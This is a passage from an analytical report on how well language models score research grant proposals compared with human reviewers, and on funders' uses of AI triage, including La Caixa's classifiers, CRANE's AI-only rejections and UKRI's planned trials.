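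Results for other documents suggest that a better model would help. On REF articles, Gemma's correlation was 84% of GPT-4o's. If the same ratio held for grants, GPT-4o's correlation with the average of the UK reviewers would have been about 0.31. A human reviewer's would be about 0.34, so GPT-4o would close more than half of the gap between Gemma and a human reviewer. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o mini on a small set of research environment statements, and the models of late 2026 ranked conference papers at least as well as a reviewer. Older open-weight models mostly stayed below 0.25 on conference papers, which is close to Gemma's result for grants.

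The main evidence against blaming the weak grant results on a weak model is a test on proposals for AI safety research, in which almost all of 19 models, including some of the strongest available, scored close to chance. The test was small and the experts had little time, but it shows that a model can be strong in general and still judge research ideas poorly. Gemma's weakness as a model also can't explain why it did worse on grants than on articles.

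### Promises instead of results

A grant proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. Thelwall and colleagues point out that scoring it means estimating both how likely the project is to succeed and how valuable success would be. A good idea for a vaccine, for instance, can fail because of unpredictable side effects.

This could be a particular problem for models. An article's abstract usually says what the researchers found, and reviewers have checked the article. A proposal has no results yet, so its summary describes what the applicant hopes to achieve and says a lot about impact, which the applicant has good reason to make sound important. When models scored abstracts for the children's hospital meeting, they agreed with reviewers most on whether the results were clear and much less on the work's likely impact.

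If the need for prediction explained the weaker grant results, human reviewers should also agree less on proposals than on finished work. The evidence is mixed. Grant reviewers agree less than journal reviewers, but reviewers of ICLR papers, who judged finished work, agreed least.

This explanation could account for Gemma's weaker results on grants than on articles, but so could missing information. A published abstract contains most of what a reader needs to know about a study, whereas a research plan omits information about the people who will do the work.

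### Old texts, small samples and mixed criteria

The Swedish study has several weaknesses that the UK study does not have. Its applications were old and partly translated, and different panels had scored them for three programmes with different aims. Sandström and Thelwall averaged scores across these programmes, assuming that a score meant the same thing in each. They also didn't know what instructions the original reviewers had received, so they based the prompt on the descriptions of the scale.

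Each of these problems could have lowered the correlations. But if age and translation had lowered them a lot, the UK result should have been clearly better than the Swedish one, since the UK applications were recent and in English, and the prompts followed the councils' published criteria. Instead, Gemma's average of five scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the experts in both countries when the Swedish input was the full text. After correcting for disagreement, the UK correlation is slightly higher (0.34 against 0.30), but this difference is well within the margin of error.

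A small sample makes a correlation less certain but doesn't systematically lower it. Some of the 1994 winners have probably listed their fellowships online, so a model could have learned who won, which would raise the correlation. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely to have helped, since models rarely know such details even about well-known articles.

### The neutron facility as a test case

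The proposals for neutron beam time also describe future work, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking typically correlated at about 0.6 with the reviewers'. If that figure is right, models can judge at least some proposals well. The conditions were favourable, since Gemini had each proposal in full. Ding and colleagues could also use a cloud model because they chose providers that do not keep the data, so a funder's concern for confidentiality doesn't necessarily rule out stronger models.

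Reviewers at ALMA, a single facility, seem to agree no more than reviewers for a national funder, even though its proposals are so similar in kind. Two independent ALMA reviewers ranked 56% to 57% of pairs alike, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, the same as for ESRC grants.

If the neutron reviewers agreed no better than that, the average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.43, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at only √0.43, or 0.65. Gemini's correlation of 0.6 would then mean that it judged the proposals almost perfectly from two pages each, which is hard to believe. Either the neutron reviewers agreed much better than ALMA's, or the method of breaking ties inflated the result.

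Breaking ties by Gemini's own ranking could have raised the correlation substantially. In the earlier example of 40 proposals in four tied groups of ten, it would have made a real correlation of about 0.4 appear as 0.6. A correlation of 0.4 would still be better than the UK result, but a stronger model with complete proposals could plausibly achieve it.

Pairwise comparison might also have helped, although ALMA's experience gives little reason to expect a large benefit. Agreement between reviewers hardly changed when ALMA switched from having panels score each proposal to having reviewers rank ten proposals. But people may bunch their scores less than models do, so models could benefit more from comparing proposals directly.

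The neutron result is therefore evidence that models can judge plans for future work, but it doesn't show which of the other differences mattered.

### Which explanations have the most support?

Disagreement among reviewers is the best-supported reason why the UK correlations are low, and range restriction is the best-supported reason why they are even lower for the panels. Neither explains why Gemma does worse than a reviewer, or worse on grants than on articles. Missing information seems the most likely cause, because it fits the results from both countries and the gap is larger for the Swedish fellowships, where the applicant mattered more. The models' limits are only the next most likely cause, because almost all the evidence for them comes from other kinds of document. The difficulty of judging future work is also plausible, but the neutron result counts against it. The age and translation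 of the Swedish texts probably mattered least.

An experiment could separate the two leading explanations for Gemma's deficit. Gemma and one of the strongest current models would each score the same recent applications twice, first from the vision and approach sections alone and then from the complete text. Some human reviewers would see only those two sections. If the correlation between their scores and those of reviewers who had read everything fell from 0.24 to about 0.19, missing information could account for all of Gemma's deficit. If it stayed at 0.24 and the stronger model matched it from the same two sections, the cause would be Gemma itself.

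Such an experiment would need to be large. If the scores from two set-ups correlate with each other at 0.5, a study of 2,267 applications would usually detect a difference of about 0.06 between their correlations with a reviewer, which is roughly the size of Gemma's deficit. With 142 applications, the difference would have to be about 0.24 to be detected as reliably. The same models and reviewers could also score articles from the funded projects, to test whether future work is harder to judge than finished work.

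## What can scores of this accuracy be used for?

Suppose a funder ranks its applications by a model's scores and rejects the lower half without anyone reading them. Some of the applications that experts would have placed in the top fifth will be in that half. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at ρ, an application that the experts score x standard deviations above average has a chance of

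Φ(−ρx / √(1 − ρ²))

of landing in the model's lower half, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. In the experts' top fifth, the average x is 1.4. With a correlation of 0.26, as Gemma had with the UK reviewers' average scores, such an application has a chance of Φ(−0.38), or about 35%, of rejection. Averaging over the whole top fifth gives the same figure.

| Correlation with expert scores | Top fifth lost if the funder rejects the lower half | Top fifth lost if it rejects the lowest tenth |
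|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 35% | 5% |
| 0.34 | 31% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 22% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 5% | under 0.1% |

The row for 0.34 shows roughly how well one human reviewer's scores would match the average of three others, so rejecting half of the applications on one person's score would be nearly as wasteful as rejecting them on Gemma's. Rejecting only a small share does much less damage, but it also saves much less work.

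These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the error of any real system. The experts' top fifth is also uncertain, since different reviewers would have chosen a partly different fifth.

### La Caixa's trained classifiers

The La Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to screen applications to its main biomedical programme, which receives 500 to 700 a year and funds about one in twenty. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. It uses three BERT-type language models, which classify text but do not write it. The foundation trained them on the full texts of past applications and the scores reviewers had given them. The system flags an application only if all three models put it in the lowest of three classes. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then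 look at the flagged application, and either can send it on to full review.

The 2025 figures in this table come from *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a news report in *Nature*.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Rescued by people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

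The 2022 trial is the most informative round because every application also went through the normal process. About 80 applications reached the final interviews. If the models had flagged 116 applications at random, they would have flagged about 17 of those 80, and a model with a correlation of 0.26 would have flagged about nine. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention only one that was flagged, so the classifiers seem to have been considerably more accurate than Gemma was on the UK applications.

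The models had the advantage of learning from the same programme's past decisions. The foundation could not use the method for its innovation programme because there was too little data and the application form and criteria had varied too much. La Caixa's results are therefore poor evidence that a general chat model, given only a list of criteria, could do the same job. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues are also the foundation's staff and suppliers.

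A quick human check is not a reliable safeguard, because the checkers chose to discard two applications that later won funding. One was the only flagged application to reach the interviews, and both checkers had agreed to discard it. It was unlike the projects that usually succeed, and some reviewers thought its impact would be too local. The other was one of 13 unflagged applications that the foundation had mixed in with the flagged ones.

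The checkers worried that knowing a model had flagged an application would prejudice them. The foundation replied that they should rescue any application they had a reasonable doubt about, since an unnecessary review does far less harm than losing a project. It also argued that if the checkers didn't know which applications the models had flagged, they would have to review every application in full.

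Some of the checkers doubted that the system was worth the trouble. In 2025 it spared the reviewers 76 of 714 full reviews (11%) but required 244 quick readings. The checkers suggested a lottery among the applications that passed the first screening, which they considered cheap and fair. The foundation objected that about 30% of the applications reaching full review were still immature, so a lottery might fund some of them.

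Now that the system is in use, its mistakes are hard to see because nobody reviews the discarded applications in full. Retraining can also reinforce these mistakes, since the foundation planned to retrain the models every year and count discarded applications as weak ones, even though they have no scores. Fully reviewing a random sample of the discarded applications would reveal the error rate and provide scores for training.

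### Half of a funding call rejected

A British research network went much further, using an AI tool to reject half of the proposals it received before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The network, CRANE, works on cybersecurity and is supported by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Its June 2026 call for small projects, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

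We can't use the calculation for rejecting the lower half to work out how many good proposals CRANE lost, because that depends on how accurate its tool was. The two obvious differences between CRANE and La Caixa are the size of the cut and CRANE's lack of a human check.

CRANE's applicants found the practice unacceptable even though the grants were small. This casts some doubt on Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion that funders might occasionally accept an AI decision on its own, for instance in an emergency or when grants are too small to justify the cost of expert review.

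### UKRI's eight measures

In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses applications, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031:

- limits on the number of applications to some calls
- larger and longer grants for government priorities
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess applications
- interviews or other checks in person for riskier awards
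- more distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals
- a trial of triage by UKRI's own staff
- a trial of scoring that weighs excellence against a call's strategic aims
- a retrospective trial of AI, comparing what it would have concluded about past applications with the actual decisions

Staff are responsible for the triage on this list, and AI plays no part yet in live decisions. UKRI also promises to keep human judgement central.

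The retrospective trial is a sensible first step because it puts no applicant at risk. But past decisions are as noisy as the reviews behind them, so a model's score could differ from a decision and be right. The applicants also didn't know that a model would score their work, so the trial can't show how they would adapt if they did know.

These plans respond to a rise in applications. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants halved, which implies that the success rate fell by more than 70%. For other funders, the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives increases from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers who reported these increases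 suspect that applicants' use of AI explains much of the growth, but they caution in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* that nobody can yet establish the link.

### Screening by topic in India

A model can do badly even at a simpler task than judging quality. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of checking whether 959 proposals to a national programme in India matched the themes of the call. One used an unnamed language model that answered yes or no, and the other used a list of keywords that people had written for the purpose. A committee had sent 323 of the proposals on to peer review.

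| Method | Proposals kept | Kept, but rejected by the committee | Rejected, but selected by the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 370 | 115 | 68 (21%) |
| Language model | 244 | 96 | 175 (54%) |

The language model was stricter than the keywords, which explains some of its losses. But a stricter filter should also keep a smaller share of items that the committee had rejected, and that share was 39% for the model and 31% for the keywords.

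This result comes from one unnamed model with one prompt, reading only the proposals' objectives, so a better set-up might well beat the keywords. Nagarajappa and colleagues make the more general point that rejecting a good proposal does much more harm than letting a weak one through, because peer review can still catch the weak one, but nobody will look again at a proposal the filter rejects. A funder that asked the model for a score instead of a yes or no could at least set the cut-off low enough that it rarely rejected good proposals.

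### Replacing one reviewer

Thelwall and colleagues also suggest that a model could replace one of the reviewers. The correlations from their study allow a rough test of this, if we assume that reviewers disagree at random and rescale Gemma's scores to have the same spread as a reviewer's. This is how well different averages would then correlate with the reviewers' shared opinion:

| Scores averaged | Correlation with the shared opinion |
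|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |

Gemma's score would make up for about half of the accuracy a funder loses by using two reviewers instead of three. Most academics turn down UKRI's requests for reviews, so the funder may not find a third reviewer, and then the right comparison is with two reviewers alone. In that case a model's score would be worth adding, provided its errors don't systematically hurt one kind of applicant. But reviewers also write comments, which the panel and the applicant use, and these figures don't include the value of those comments.

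A project at the Open University, Sheffield and Salford is testing models for triage, as a third reviewer, as a "meta-reviewer" that combines the other reviews, and as a set of specialists that each score one criterion (Open University, *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*).

### Ties, bias checks and citation counts

Some funders already use a lottery to choose among applications of similar merit. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using a model instead, since one whose scores correlate positively with experts' scores should choose slightly better than chance. But the gain would be small, because tied applications differ little in quality and models are least accurate at ranking such applications. A lottery also treats every tied applicant the same, and nobody can influence it by rewriting a summary. The case for using a model here is weak unless it is much more accurate than Gemma.

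A funder could also look for mistakes or bias in human reviews by rereading any application that a model scored much higher than the reviewers did. When the model's scores have a correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer's, a disagreement is weak evidence that the reviewer was wrong, and models have biases too. A disagreement could therefore justify a second look but not a different score. A more promising idea, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite, is to train a model on past reviews and then examine what it has learned. If its scores are biased towards certain kinds of applicant, the reviewers' scores probably were too.

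The case for using models is stronger where the alternative is a citation count, since in most fields models' scores match experts' scores better than citation counts do. *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models* (Thelwall, 2025) argues that models' scores could reflect rigour and originality as well as influence, and suggests that the REF's assessors might one day receive these scores in place of citation data. For now, Thelwall thinks there are too many unknowns for any important use, and he would start with minor roles in support of peer review.

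Citations have some advantages over model scores that a correlation doesn't measure. Anyone can check citations, their biases have been studied for decades, and they don't vanish. *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation* (Thelwall, 2025) gives the imagined example of an author who has 20 excellent papers according to one model and only five according to the next year's model. It proposes averaging scores over many articles, or fixing each score permanently once a model has given it.

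### Applicants who write for the model

If a model's score matters, applicants will try to raise it. Thelwall expects that authors would oversell their work in abstracts, and that journals might let them if models' scores replaced impact factors. This would make abstracts less useful to everyone.

His partial answer is that reviewers guard against unsupported claims in articles, and that there are many models and they change often, so text written to score well with one may not score well with the next. This is less reassuring for grants, because in a triage nobody has checked the application before the model scores it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that a nonsensical application that scored well would still fail at peer review, and would only waste some reviewers' time. This reply holds as long as people review everything the model passes. But if the model passes a fixed number of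 applications, each one that gets through by gaming the model takes the place of another.

### Unusual ideas and neglected topics

La Caixa's classifiers judge applications only by comparing them with past ones, so they may flag a proposal because it is new. The foundation relies on human checkers to notice this, but they missed such a case in the trial. Thelwall and colleagues raise a similar concern about general models. They expect human experts to be more open than these models to an emerging problem, such as a new virus, and more willing to protect variety within a field.

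Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe how a field can stay neglected. One researcher wants to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers, and has no dataset, agreed measures or partners. Another wants to study an English-language system and has all three. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if it always decides that way, the smaller language will remain poorly studied because it was poorly studied before.

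Human panels made those decisions, so this doesn't justify keeping the present system. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025) argues that the system already favours senior researchers over newcomers and new ideas, and that AI could disrupt it. A model could do so if it judged ideas without knowing whose they were, but one that learned from past decisions would be more likely to preserve the preferences behind them.

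### Confidentiality and responsibility

Applications contain unpublished ideas, and a funder that sends them to a company's model has to trust the company with those ideas. Partly for this reason, the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had both banned reviewers from using generative AI by 2023. A funder can keep applications in-house by running an open-weight model, though its scores will be less accurate.

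UK funding councils design the review process but leave most of the judgement to academics. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if models replaced reviewers, the councils would become responsible for that judgement and would have to monitor the models for bias and reassure both the government and researchers. They add that a commercial model may reflect its owner's politics, which could affect funding for sensitive subjects such as gender identity.

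EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, so La Caixa leaves the final decision to human reviewers. But the reviewers do only a superficial check and have an incentive to agree with the models. As of 2024, rejected applicants could not appeal, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues called a major concern.

### The same mistake everywhere

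A model's errors do more damage if several funders use it, because its scores reflect much the same preferences for every application. Suppose a good application has a 35% chance of rejection at each of three funders. If their errors are independent, all three will reject it about 4% of the time. If all three use the same model and receive nearly the same text, the chance that all three reject it could approach 35%.

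Funders could reduce this risk by using different models, but that would help less than using different people, because models tend to make similar mistakes. A model's repeated error is at least easier to find than one reviewer's prejudice, because a funder can run thousands of old applications through the model and check whether some group scores lower than expected from its reviews. The funder can then correct the scores or stop using them.

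### What academics will accept

Surveys cited by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues found that researchers see great potential in AI for routine work but want it only in a supporting role. Thelwall and colleagues recommend caution and cite a 2025 study by Watermeyer and others in which UK academics were reluctant to let AI evaluate them. Better accuracy might change some minds, but it wouldn't have answered the objection to CRANE's triage, which was that nobody had read the proposals.

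Thelwall bases his proposals for responsible use on the Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 set of ten principles for using citation data, most of which apply to language models' scores with little change. For example, evaluators should use scores to support expert judgement, allow for differences between fields, and avoid reading too much into small differences in scores. He adds that they should match the prompt to the purpose of the evaluation and remember that another model may give different scores.

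By his account, today's major models fail two of the original principles, which require that the process be open and that the people being evaluated can check the data. An evaluator could partly fix this by using an offline model and publishing the prompt and the random seed, a number that makes the model's random choices repeatable. An applicant could then reproduce the score exactly. But anyone who had these details before the deadline could test drafts on the model, so a funder would have to publish them after its decisions and change the model or the prompt for the next round.
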